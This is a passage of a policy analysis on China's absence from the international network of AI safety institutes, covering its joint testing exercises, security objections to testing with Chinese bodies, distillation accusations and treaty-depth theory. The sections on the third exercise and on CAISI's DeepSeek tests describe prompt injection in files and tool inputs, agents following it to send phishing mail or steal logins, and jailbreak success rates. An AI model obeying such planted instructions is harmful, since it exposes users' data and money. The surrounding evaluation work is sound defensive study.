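The host governments' aims explain more of the widening, which began in Seoul. The UK government's *About the AI Seoul Summit 2024* says the hosts themselves added the two new themes. The British government, which was most closely identified with the safety agenda, was one of the hosts.

France then made its summit about "action". CSIS reads this as a deliberate move by President Emmanuel Macron from risk management to optimism and AI adoption. France announced more than €109 billion of investment commitments around the event. India wanted "demonstrable impact" and inclusive growth. It used its summit to launch Indian AI models and announced more than $250 billion in infrastructure pledges, according to IAPS.

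The host of a summit chooses the theme and the guests, and usually writes the first draft of the summit statement. Hosts that want to attract AI companies have a reason to talk about opportunity instead of disaster, whether or not China attends.

#### The United States

Donald Trump's return to the White House in January 2025 came too late to have caused the shift in Paris. Leaders in Seoul were already calling the next meeting the "AI Action Summit" in May 2024, six months before the American election. The Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) shows that officials circulated the Paris statement for adoption on 7 February, several days before Vance spoke. The statement kept the language that Washington reportedly disliked.

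The United States probably had more influence than China on the New Delhi declaration, and is the more likely of the two to have weakened it. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, led a delegation that openly rejected global governance of AI, and the United States then endorsed a declaration full of assurances that everything in it was optional. The same delegation would probably not have signed the Seoul ministers' commitments on thresholds and outside evaluation. China, by contrast, had gone to New Delhi asking for more international governance.

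#### Developing countries

Many developing countries wanted access to computing power, skills and affordable models, and more of them attended as the summits expanded. This explains much of what governments added, but not why they dropped catastrophic risk, since India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda had all signed the Seoul ministers' warnings about weapons and evasion of human control. Detailed wording is harder to agree on with more participants, however, and CSIS thought the size of the Paris summit had made consensus much more difficult.

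The Paris and New Delhi texts would probably have been much the same without China. France and India would still have wanted to promote investment and access, and the American objections in Paris had nothing to do with who else was signing.

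## How the network of safety institutes was formed without China

The Network grew out of the leaders' session in Seoul in May 2024, which China did not attend. The leaders' *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024) declared a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners" but did not define "key partners".

The leaders also said the institutes could share information about models' capabilities and risks, monitor harms and safety incidents, exchange or jointly build tests and datasets, and set up shared technical resources. All of this was optional, and they wanted the cooperation to rest on "reciprocity", so a government that received information could expect to give some back.

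The UK government's *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes* described the agreement as building on the Bletchley Declaration, which China had signed. The leaders also cited the outcome of Sunak's closed session on testing, so the Network came mainly from the part of the first summit that excluded China.

### The founding meeting in San Francisco

The US commerce and state departments hosted the Network's first meeting on 20 and 21 November 2024. It was a working meeting for technical staff, and developers, academics and civil society groups also attended. The ten members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024), they set out four areas of work:

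- Research: advance the study of risks and capabilities, and share the most relevant results.
- Testing: work towards common best practices, possibly through joint tests and by sharing the results of national ones.
- Guidance: develop shared approaches to questions such as how to interpret a test.
- Inclusion: engage countries "in all regions of the world" by sharing information and technical tools.

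The fourth area might seem to cover China, but the members offered outsiders information and tools, not a seat.

The United States became the network's first chair. NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International* also announced more than $11 million from governments and philanthropies for research on AI-generated content. Of that money, $3.8 million soon looked doubtful because it was to come through USAID, the American aid agency, which the Trump administration then largely dismantled (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*).

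### How a country gets in

Before the San Francisco meeting, the Network had no written admission rule. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) found no formal procedure for judging eligibility or making decisions, and described the Network as more a gathering of separate bodies than a body in its own right. *Safer together*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy website, urged the members to agree on "clear criteria and terms for membership" in San Francisco, where they planned to discuss governance. The UK government's December 2025 announcement of changes to the Network, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, described a new coordinating role but no admission procedure.

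Signing the Seoul founding text was neither necessary nor sufficient for membership in the network. Germany and Italy signed it but did not become members, and only the EU delegation represented them in San Francisco. Kenya became a member without signing. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) reports that the change from the list of signatories became clear in September 2024, when Raimondo and Antony Blinken, the American secretary of state, announced the participants.

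A country did not need a safety institute to join the Network. The hosts said in NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Raimondo and U.S. Secretary of State Blinken Announce* (2024) that each member would send experts from its safety institute "or equivalent government-backed scientific office". Kenya and Australia had no institute when the Network began, and France did not announce its own until the following January.

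According to CSIS, the network had no formal leader and worked by consensus, or by letting members opt in to projects, because they had not agreed on any other method. The British and American institutes acted as the secretariat, organising meetings and passing on information. A new member would probably need the consent of all ten existing members, and American opposition alone would probably be enough to keep China out.

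### Three explanations for China's absence

In early 2025, DigiChina reported that observers were privately discussing three explanations for China's absence from the network. The organisers may have wanted only like-minded partners, China may have been too slow to set up an institute, or Chinese officials may have feared the embarrassment of announcing an institute and then not being invited. DigiChina could not establish which explanation was right, and more than one may be.

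The explanation with the most evidence is that the organisers wanted like-minded partners. Elmgren and Guest state in *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?*, published the week of the San Francisco meeting, that China was not invited. When Raimondo announced the meeting, she said her government's work on AI included close coordination with "our allies and like-minded partners". In a recorded message to the meeting, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, stressed that the Chinese Communist Party must not get to "write the rules of the road", according to TIME. CSIS recommended the Network to American readers partly as a chance to extend US leadership and to shape safety practices that would mostly affect American companies, and a government with that aim has little reason to invite its main competitor.

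Raimondo was open to some Chinese participation, though. In ABC News' *Biden administration to host international AI safety meeting in San Francisco*, she said that every country ought to be able to agree on keeping AI away from nuclear weapons and bioterrorism, and that officials were still working out "who else might come in terms of scientists". DigiChina reports that individuals from Chinese institutions that do similar work to a safety institute joined some of the San Francisco meetings, without formal membership. The Americans were apparently willing to include Chinese scientists in some discussions, but not to have China as a member.

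China's lack of a national institute in November 2024 is a weaker explanation for its absence from the network. Rivalry at home was one reason it had none. Singer and colleagues describe months of debate over what form a Chinese institute should take and who should lead it. Several groups seemed to be bidding for the role, including new bodies in Beijing and Shanghai, and some put up websites claiming to represent a Chinese institute. A foreign host wanting to invite China's official counterpart would not have known whom to contact.

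But the hosts had said that an equivalent scientific office would do. China had candidates, including the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank inside the industry ministry that already evaluated AI models. The hosts accepted Kenya and Australia without institutes, so they could also have asked Beijing to name CAICT or another body. The lack of an institute made it easier to exclude China, but it would not have prevented the hosts from inviting it.

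There is little evidence for the third explanation, that China feared a refusal. Elmgren and Guest reason that China would have been embarrassed to copy a Western model in order to join a Western-led club and then be left out. That is plausible and fits the timing. Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, two of China's best-known computer scientists, publicly called for a Chinese institute in July 2024 so that China could take part in the growing network, but no official announcement came that year. A bureaucratic quarrel would explain the delay equally well. The third explanation also depends on the first, since Chinese officials are unlikely to have feared a refusal unless they thought the organisers wanted to keep China out.

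Shortly before the San Francisco meeting, two Chinese scholars gave a more flattering account of China's absence. In *Can't leave China out of AI*, Li and Li (2024) wrote that China was absent not because it was indifferent to safety but because it intended to "distance itself from the Global West-centric efforts to set global norms". They pointed out that China had not signed the Seoul agreement, but the hosts had not invited China to the session that adopted it, so the missing signature does not show that China chose to stay out. Li and Li also end by insisting that nobody should exclude China from setting global norms, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it was keeping away on purpose. They may still be right about part of Beijing's thinking, because China has long preferred to discuss AI governance at the United Nations.

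### What happened after China launched a counterpart

China removed the most obvious obstacle to joining the Network, its lack of a safety institute, when CnAISDA debuted in Paris in February 2025. According to DigiChina, CnAISDA presents itself as China's representative in talks and joint work with similar institutions abroad. It is a coalition of existing institutions, but so are the Canadian and French members of the Network. If the lack of an institute had been the main problem, China should have been able to join fairly soon afterward.

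China has not joined the network. The members have since met in Vancouver in July 2025, San Diego in December 2025 and Seoul in July 2026, and there were still ten of them at the last meeting. This counts against the idea that China only needed an institute to join. It also weakens the idea that fear of a snub was decisive, because China launched CnAISDA as an equivalent of the foreign institutes without any promise of membership.

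It is not publicly known whether CnAISDA has ever asked to join the Network, so China's absence does not prove that anyone turned it down. The Network may simply have stopped growing, since no other country has joined either. Raimondo, in remarks published by the U.S. Department of Commerce, spoke of ten members "with more underway", but the number has not changed. India announced its own institute in January 2025, a month before CnAISDA's debut, but is not a member.

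The politics had also changed by the time China had an institute to offer, because the Trump administration was in office. Singer and colleagues saw little American appetite for working with CnAISDA, citing proposed legislation to restrict AI research with China. One of CnAISDA's members, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is also on the Entity List, which subjects organisations to American export restrictions. A Chinese institute might have had a better chance of joining the network in 2024 than in 2025, though the evidence from San Francisco suggests the chance was never large.

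### What the Network has produced

The Network's most substantial work is three joint testing exercises. In each, members ran tests on the same models to learn how to test, not to decide whether a model was safe.

| Results published | Models | Languages | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Several | Academic knowledge, invented facts, multilingual ability |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 (27B) | Ten, including Mandarin and Cantonese | Privacy, crime, intellectual property, resistance to jailbreaks, hacking |
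| July 2025 | Two unnamed models as agents, two more as judges | Nine, including Mandarin | Fraud, leaks of sensitive information, hacking |

The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first exercise as a pilot. They found that small differences in method, or in how the model was optimised to run, could change test results. Two institutes could therefore test the same model and report different scores without either making a mistake.

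The second exercise was much larger. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), members produced 6,000 newly translated prompts to test whether a model's safeguards worked equally well in different languages. Another AI model graded the answers, and people fluent in each language checked the grades. The automatic grades looked fairly similar across languages, but the human reviewers disagreed with them in several, especially Telugu and Farsi, which have less training data. Reviewers working in the same language also disagreed with each other, so the members called for more detailed grading rules. For hacking tests, members agreed in advance on how to prompt the model, which saved time afterwards.

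In the third exercise, members tested agents, which are models that can use software tools to carry out tasks. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 79 tasks on fraud and 79 on leaks of sensitive information. In some tasks, the user asked for something plainly criminal, such as finding a fake passport. In others, the request was harmless, but a file the agent had to open contained an instruction to send private data or money to a stranger. An agent passed these only if it ignored that instruction and still did the job. All the tools were simulated, so no mistake could do real damage.

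Singapore led that part and Britain led the hacking part, where the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Members can choose whether to take part in a particular test, and the United States is not on the list of participants, although the Australian Department of Industry lists it as attending the Vancouver meeting where members discussed the findings.

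In San Diego, the members gave the Network its present name and made Britain its coordinator. The new name replaces "safety" with "measurement, evaluation and science", which fairly describes what they had been doing.

The members released their first best-practice guide in July 2026, around the time of the Seoul meeting. It is for third-party evaluators, who do not work for the developer and may not work for a government either. According to UK AISI, the guide covers how to define a test's purpose, choose suitable benchmarks, make results comparable, improve elicitation step by step, keep logs, and find faults in the test itself. The members plan further guidance, particularly on agents.

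#### What Chinese testers can already use

Most of this is public. Anyone in China can read the guide, the mission statement and the reports on the second and third exercises. The named models all have open weights, so a laboratory in Shanghai can download them and repeat many of the tests. Nearly all the fraud and leak tasks in the third exercise came from published datasets, and Seah and colleagues describe how they adapted them, how they scored each answer and which languages they used. A competent Chinese team could easily build something similar.

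The members do not share everything with outsiders. France contributed an internal set of hacking tests to the second exercise, and one of the two agents in the third was a closed model that the report does not name. The members may also share results from their national tests privately. Chinese experts can use the finished guide, but they had no vote on it. Like other outsiders, they also miss the discussions where testers explain what went wrong and argue over what the guidance should recommend.

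### What the members lose without China

The members could lose three things: data on Chinese models, common methods and early warning of danger.

The Network's members lose less data from China's absence than one might expect, because American and British testers have examined DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3 without help from the Chinese government. The Network could also have tested Chinese models without China as a member, but the three models it has named came from American and French companies.

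Open weights do not give foreign testers access to Chinese models before release, or to the results of tests that Chinese institutions have run. Membership might not provide pre-release access either. Adan and colleagues advised even the existing members against sharing unreleased models across the whole Network, partly because of the risk of leaks, and thought developers would rather deal with individual governments. Excluding China is more likely to deprive members of Chinese test results. CAICT and other CnAISDA institutions run evaluations on subjects ranging from content the state dislikes to whether a model would help someone make dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues caution that the quality of these evaluations is sometimes unclear, and regular technical meetings would be a good way for foreign testers to judge it.

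The loss of common methods is probably more serious. The Network's pilot showed that small differences in procedure can change a result, and China is now developing its own procedures. In the month the Network completed its guide, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported that Chinese authorities had begun building a state-led benchmark for problems such as data leaks and hallucinations. If a Chinese institute and a British one later disagree about whether a model is dangerous, they may not be able to tell whether the disagreement comes from the model or the test. Chinese testers could avoid some of this problem by following the published guide, but they have less reason to adopt rules they did not help write.

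In principle, a Chinese seat could matter most for early warning. A dangerous ability might first appear in a Chinese laboratory, or an attack using AI might begin in China and spread. The leaders in Seoul mentioned monitoring safety incidents, and *Safer together* proposed that the institutes agree on data sharing and emergency communication so that they could respond quickly. Since then, however, the ten members have announced work on test methods and AI-generated content but no system for reporting incidents, so there is no shared warning system from which China is excluded.

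Members can also talk to Chinese institutions outside the Network. UK AISI met in October 2024 with the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which hosted the meeting and was one of the city bodies that had competed for the national role. Singapore has worked with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on adversarial testing. People can pass on a warning through such contacts if they trust each other, but the contacts depend on individual institutions, and the warning would not automatically reach the other members.

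## Security objections to testing frontier models with Chinese state bodies

The Network's exercises mostly used open-weight models, so a Chinese participant would have learned few secrets from them. Testing an unreleased American model for its ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks would be much more sensitive. Critics of including a Chinese state body in such tests worry about leaks, military links and the copying of American technology. These worries are well founded for only some parts of a test.

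### What changes hands in a joint test

Five things can pass between institutes that test a model together.

| What changes hands | What a rival state could gain | How it helps safety | Can testers withhold it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Outputs to train its own models on; a possible way into the developer's systems | Outsiders can check the developer's claims | Yes, if the model is closed |
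| Elicitation methods | Ways to get more out of its own models | Tests are less likely to underestimate a model | Partly, but scores become harder to compare |
| Questions on dangerous subjects | Hints about weapons; a target to train towards | Testers measure the same ability | Yes |
| Results | Knowledge of which models are most useful for doing harm | Warning of dangerous abilities | Partly, by publishing only a summary |
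| Knowledge of weaknesses | Ways past the safeguards of models in use | Developers can fix the fault | Yes, but others with the same fault stay exposed |

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) identifies four dangers in working with a rival on AI safety. The work could advance dangerous AI abilities everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose secrets about other sensitive subjects, or give the rival an opening to do damage. Bucknall and colleagues think evaluations are unlikely to advance dangerous abilities directly, because measuring a model does not improve it, though developers may treat a difficult test as a target.

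Access to the model carries the most risk. Joint exercises may give collaborators privileged access to the model and to the systems that run the test, and Bucknall and colleagues warn that a collaborator could compromise either. Serious tests also produce a lot of text. When UK AISI and CAISI set Kimi K3 to attack a simulated company network, each of the ten attempts could use up to 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words), for a total of up to a billion, although much of that is usually text the model rereads. If the model's safeguards are off, as they were for the American models in that test, the transcripts include answers that ordinary customers never see.

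The safety institute in a developer's home country can avoid most of these security risks by running the test itself and giving its partners only the scores. The partners then have to trust the scores, which is hard for governments that distrust each other.

Elicitation methods are the most awkward to share, because testers and developers use the same techniques. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step". Testers use this instruction to find out the most a model can do, and some developers now build it into their products to improve performance. A government that shares its best elicitation methods may therefore help a rival's industry.

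Withholding elicitation methods also carries a risk. Chinese testers with weak methods could underestimate a Chinese model's abilities and pass it as safe. Once the developer had published the weights, attackers anywhere could look for better methods. The United States has helped a rival with safety in a similar case. In the early 1960s, it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. However, early versions of those devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapon secrets, and elicitation methods are harder to separate from the abilities they bring out.

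The risk of revealing test questions is easier to address. Anyone trying to build a model that helps make biological weapons could use a set of questions on the subject to measure progress, so governments have good reason to keep such questions secret. Bucknall and colleagues mention early demonstrations of secure environments in which one party can test a model without revealing the questions. If these environments become reliable, two governments could compare a model's scores on a test that only one of them has read.

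Canada's institute would withhold only dangerous datasets and details of how testers get past safeguards, which is roughly the right policy. Testers could still share how they design and score tests and what they found in general. The policy leaves open how much to share with a rival about elicitation, the methods used to draw out a model's abilities. The answer probably has to depend on the subject, since methods for eliciting skill at translation matter much less than methods for eliciting skill at hacking.

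### Ties to the state and the military

CnAISDA does not test models itself, but Singer and colleagues name three of its member institutions that do: CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI). A foreign institute that worked with CAICT should assume that CAICT's parent, the industry ministry, could see whatever the institute shared.

Another member, the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), is under the same ministry and also serves the military industry. It says this work includes testing services and helping to develop and convert products of military-civilian innovation. Singer and colleagues call CCID the most surprising participant in CnAISDA because it has little connection to AI. They suggest it may be there to provide administrative support, as it does for industry associations, or to represent industrial development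 interests.

CCID's membership is a good reason not to give sensitive material to CnAISDA as a whole, but a weaker reason to refuse a narrow exercise with another member, as long as the material would do little harm if CCID saw it too.

The American government has made a more direct accusation against BAAI, which it put on the Entity List in March 2025. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), BAAI acquired or tried to acquire American products "in support of China's military modernization" and developed large AI models and chips for defence. The notice gives no evidence for these claims.

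BAAI rejected the accusation. *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List* (Cheng, 2025) reports that BAAI said its research is publicly accessible and that it had taken part in international discussions of AI safety. BAAI also described itself as a private non-profit institution, according to ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list*. These claims do not rule out defence work, since an institution can publish its research and also work for the military. But without the American evidence, outsiders cannot tell how close the academy's military ties are.

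An exporter needs a licence to send the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) anything covered by American export rules, and officials refuse these licences by default. The rules cover software and technical information as well as hardware, so an American institute probably could not send BAAI unpublished testing tools. They generally do not cover published information, so BAAI can still read published guides and papers.

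The listing would also be hard to undo. A committee of officials from several departments, including Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, adds organisations by majority vote but removes them only by unanimous vote. One department could therefore keep BAAI on the list even if the others wanted to work with it on safety.

American suspicion extends to developers that have made safety promises. In January 2025, the same committee added several companies in the Zhipu group, which had joined the company pledge in Seoul eight months earlier (Federal Register, 2025). The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) devoted an annex of its November report on Chinese models to Zhipu and the Chinese military's cyberspace force. An American official who proposed a joint hacking test with Zhipu would find it very hard to get approval.

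### The distillation accusation

Accusations of distillation added to the mistrust during 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic said early in the year that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax were distilling their models on a large scale, and the White House made a similar charge in April, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

In September, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, published a much more detailed version. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (formerly Zhipu). The agencies said that these companies had extracted billions of tokens in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, using intermediaries to get around the American companies' regional restrictions. They called distillation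 the core of the companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement".

The agencies wrote that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, a weaker claim than that it ordered them or that Chinese testing institutes took part. The accusation still matters for joint testing, because a government that tolerates distillation might also tolerate the misuse of test transcripts.

Some details of the advisory are doubtful. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek distilled several American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But those American models include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, and DeepSeek had released R1 early that year. Either the dates are wrong or the agencies matched some of the American models with the wrong Chinese ones. The general accusation could still be true, and it fits earlier complaints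 from OpenAI and Anthropic, though both companies have a commercial interest in making it.

China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless and without legal basis. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a ministry spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and said some had disclosed distilling many Chinese models. The spokesperson accused Washington of trying to keep a monopoly on computing power and data, and threatened "resolute countermeasures" if it acted against Chinese companies.

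The ministry is right that distillation is a normal technique, and the American agencies agree. They complain that the Chinese companies evaded access restrictions and broke the terms of use. Distilling an open model whose licence permits it is different, so the ministry's comparison does not address the main complaint.

If Chinese companies already collect billions of tokens from American models for distillation, as they are accused of doing, a joint test of a publicly sold model would add little to what they have. A test of an unreleased model, or of a version without safeguards, could add much more. Distillation is therefore a strong argument only against sharing models of those two kinds.

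### Why developers would probably refuse

No government could arrange a joint test of a closed model without the developer's cooperation, and American developers would probably refuse. They would be showing an unreleased product to a state whose companies compete with them, and they recently accused some of those companies of copying their work. Outside testing of American models has mostly depended on the companies' consent, so an American official who promised access might not be able to provide it.

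Chinese testers could try to get around the companies' restrictions by buying access through an intermediary, but they would have trouble trusting the results. The NSA, CISA and FBI advised American companies to look for new accounts that immediately use as much as they can, and to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers so that the answers would be less useful for training. A laboratory running thousands of test questions from a new account would look much like a distiller, so it could unknowingly receive deliberately worse answers and conclude that a dangerous model was harmless.

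Chinese developers also have reasons to be careful about letting American officials test their models before release. CAISI's tasks include assessing "adversary AI systems" and checking them for security vulnerabilities and malign foreign influence. When it published its first results on DeepSeek, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed why relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". A Chinese company that gave CAISI early access would be helping an office whose findings American officials use to promote the company's competitors.

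China's commerce ministry has said the country is willing to discuss AI with the United States on the basis of equality and mutual benefit. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) noted that the September dispute came shortly before planned talks. Equality would be difficult to achieve in testing because American institutes can already download most leading Chinese models. An equal exchange would presumably require the United States to offer access to closed American models, which the security objections rule out.

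### American tests of Chinese models

The American government has tested Chinese models since 2025 without China's cooperation. President Trump's AI Action Plan instructed CAISI to test them and publish the results.

| Date | Chinese models | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Behind the best American models on almost every benchmark; much weaker security |
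| November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | The most capable Chinese model at its release; behind leading American models |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About eight months behind; 32% on difficult hacking challenges, compared with 71% for GPT-5.5 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 (with UK AISI) | 32% on a test of writing software exploits, compared with an average of 76% for top American models |

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. When testers used a common technique for getting past safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The testers also planted malicious instructions in the material that agents had to handle. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were 12 times more likely to follow these instructions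 than agents built on American frontier models. In the simulation, some of the DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails or stole login details.

In its November test, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking was the best Chinese model at the time of its release. It also wrote that a growing number of Chinese companies were working at the domestic frontier.

In the April test, CAISI gave DeepSeek V4 Pro an overall score of 800 and GPT-5.5 a score of 1,260. On the institute's scale, that gap means GPT-5.5 had about twelve times DeepSeek's odds of solving a given task. If DeepSeek's model had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time.

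In the July tests, Kimi K3 was far behind the most capable American models at an especially dangerous skill, exploiting software flaws. Testers asked it to exploit 41 real flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser. It never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, while the American models did so in 20 of the 41 cases on average. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports overall scores of 32.2% for Kimi K3 and 76.2% for the American models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

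#### How far to trust them

One reason for caution is the political framing of the first evaluation, which Lutnick presented as a contest of "American vs. adversary AI". The evaluation also reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did. That is useful to someone choosing a chatbot but has little to do with weapons, hacking or loss of control. Putting it beside the security results makes the evaluation look more like an argument against buying Chinese products.

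The cost comparisons depend heavily on which American model CAISI chooses. In September 2025, it found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. In April 2026, it found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. DeepSeek's newer model may simply have been better value, but GPT-5.4 mini was the only American model that met the criteria for that comparison. CAISI deserves some credit for publishing a result that favoured a Chinese company.

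The Kimi K3 results are preliminary. CAISI and UK AISI estimated the model's overall hacking ability from a single benchmark, so the margin of error is wider than for other models. They published on 23 July, before Moonshot's planned deadline for releasing the weights, and the way the model was hosted limited which tests they could run. American testers may also be better at getting the most out of American models, which would make Chinese models look weaker than they are.

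In its DeepSeek test, CAISI used the developer's recommended settings and checked its set-up by reproducing DeepSeek's own score on a public set of science questions. This is fairly good evidence that CAISI did not handicap the model by accident.

The House Homeland Security Committee has nearly the opposite worry, that ordinary tests are too lenient on Chinese models. In its report, the committee warns that the models' behaviour and security can differ in ways these tests may not detect. This could be true of any model, and the remedy would be better tests. But the problem limits what a good score can prove, especially when the developer has not explained how it trained the model.

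None of these criticisms accounts for differences as large as 94% versus 8%, or 20 successes versus none. The tests are good evidence that the Chinese models were weaker at hacking than the best American ones and, in DeepSeek's case, easier to misuse. They are much less useful for persuading Chinese officials, who had no part in choosing the benchmarks and can dismiss the results as American propaganda.

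### Comparing tests without sharing secrets

Supporters of cooperation do not need to show that China can be trusted with everything in the first table. Bucknall and colleagues compared four areas of technical safety work and judged that rivals could cooperate more easily on verification and shared protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations.

Verification means confirming a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power a developer used to train it. It is often safer than open-ended testing because the two sides can agree beforehand on what they will reveal. The paper compares it to the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over each other's territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. But inspectors in a data centre might learn about its security, and a country that helped build a verification tool could hide a flaw in it that allowed cheating. The paper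 suggests developing such tools in public and paying people who find flaws.

Protocols are written procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident or rules for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release. Negotiators can write them using what both sides already know. The main danger is political, because governments and companies often try to shape international standards to their own advantage.

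The paper puts evaluations among the harder areas for cooperation but does not recommend avoiding them. It argues that rivals could safely work on making tests more reliable, or on less sensitive subjects such as false and biased content. However, its ranking is based on judgement, and it does not measure the benefits of cooperation. The easier areas may not be the most useful. For example, rivals could safely negotiate a shared definition of an incident, but that would not show whether a new model can help someone make a pathogen.

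#### Sharing methods and keeping the data

The simplest way to address the security objections is to share testing methods but keep dangerous data private. Two institutes could agree on how many attempts a model gets, which tools it may use and how to score its answers, while each writes its own questions about biology or hacking. They could also use the same software. CAISI ran its DeepSeek agent tests with Inspect, a publicly available testing framework from the British institute. Bucknall and colleagues think general frameworks like this probably reveal no sensitive information.

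If a Chinese institute and an American one used the same procedure with different questions, this would remove some causes of disagreement but not all of them. A difference in their scores might only mean that one set of questions was harder. The institutes could reduce this problem by first comparing their methods on a shared set of harmless questions.

#### Running the same test separately

Each institute could also test the same open-weight model on its own computers and exchange results. No institute would need access to another's systems, and the published weights would reveal nothing new. If the two sides got different scores, they could check whether their methods explained the difference. CAISI did a small version of this on its own when it reproduced DeepSeek's score.

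Either side could easily cheat in such an exercise by holding back its best elicitation methods or reporting a low score for a model from its own country. Cheating is limited because anyone else can repeat the test. A more serious limitation is that the two sides would learn little about closed American models, which are the most capable, even if their results on an open model agreed closely. They would mainly learn how far to trust each other's methods, at very little risk.

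#### Testing open-weight models

Governments can also keep testing open-weight models without anyone's permission. This removes much of the reason for Western institutes to test jointly with China, because they can already download most of the leading Chinese models. China benefits less, because its testers can download only the weaker American models. Western access also depends on Chinese companies continuing to publish their weights.

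*China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) cites analysts who say that as Chinese models improve, Beijing may come to see their open release as a security risk. If it restricted the release of the strongest ones, Western governments would need permission to test them thoroughly, as China now does with American models, and would have much more reason to offer something in return.

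## How wider membership changes what a forum can agree

Besides security, one reason to keep China out of a forum is that a larger and more divided group may only be able to agree on weaker rules. Political scientists describe this as a trade-off between breadth and depth. Breadth is how many of the relevant countries a forum includes, and depth is how much it requires of them beyond what they would do anyway. If the trade-off holds for AI, admitting China would extend a forum's rules to more frontier developers but weaken those rules for everyone.

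### Why deep agreements are rare

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) defined depth in this way in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*. They were replying to scholars who had found that governments usually keep their treaties without any threat of punishment, and who had concluded that enforcement matters little. Downs and colleagues objected that governments choose which treaties to sign, and may have a good record of compliance only because they sign easy ones. They gave the example of a school orchestra that loses three quarters of its rehearsals but still makes few mistakes because it has switched to easier music.

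A model of two countries that start with tariffs of 100% and agree to cut them equally illustrates the problem. Both gain from the agreement, but each would gain more in the short run by cheating, and the temptation grows faster than the benefit as the cuts get deeper. The only deterrent is the threat that the other country will raise its tariffs again. Under the model's assumptions, a threat to raise them for two periods is enough to sustain a cut of 5%, and even a threat to raise them permanently sustains a cut of only about 37%.

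The Bletchley Declaration required so little that compliance by China, or by any other signatory, would be weak evidence that the country would keep a demanding agreement.

A demanding agreement can work if violations are easy to detect and expensive. For more than twenty years, tankers discharged far more oil at sea than international rules allowed. Compliance became almost perfect after governments switched in 1978 to requiring special ballast tanks. Governments could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, and detention cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Neither the AI summits nor the Network can do anything comparable to a developer that skips a safety test.

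Keeping a forum small is another possible remedy. In 1996, Downs and colleagues suggested that if members excluded governments likely to break the rules often, the rest might be able to set and enforce a higher standard, but they did not know whether this trade-off was real. Two years later, they argued that agreements tend to become deeper if they start small.

*Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (Gilligan 2004) gives a simplified version of a 1998 model. Eleven governments differ in how much pollution they would like to allow. Those that join an agreement vote on one limit for all members, and the median member's preferred limit wins. If all eleven join, the sixth strictest government gets its preferred limit, but if only the five strictest join, the third strictest does. This is an argument for starting with the most committed governments and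 admitting others as they become willing to accept a strict limit. But an agreement among five countries does not limit pollution from the other six, so the model does not prove that the smaller group is better.

### Unanimity and the least willing government

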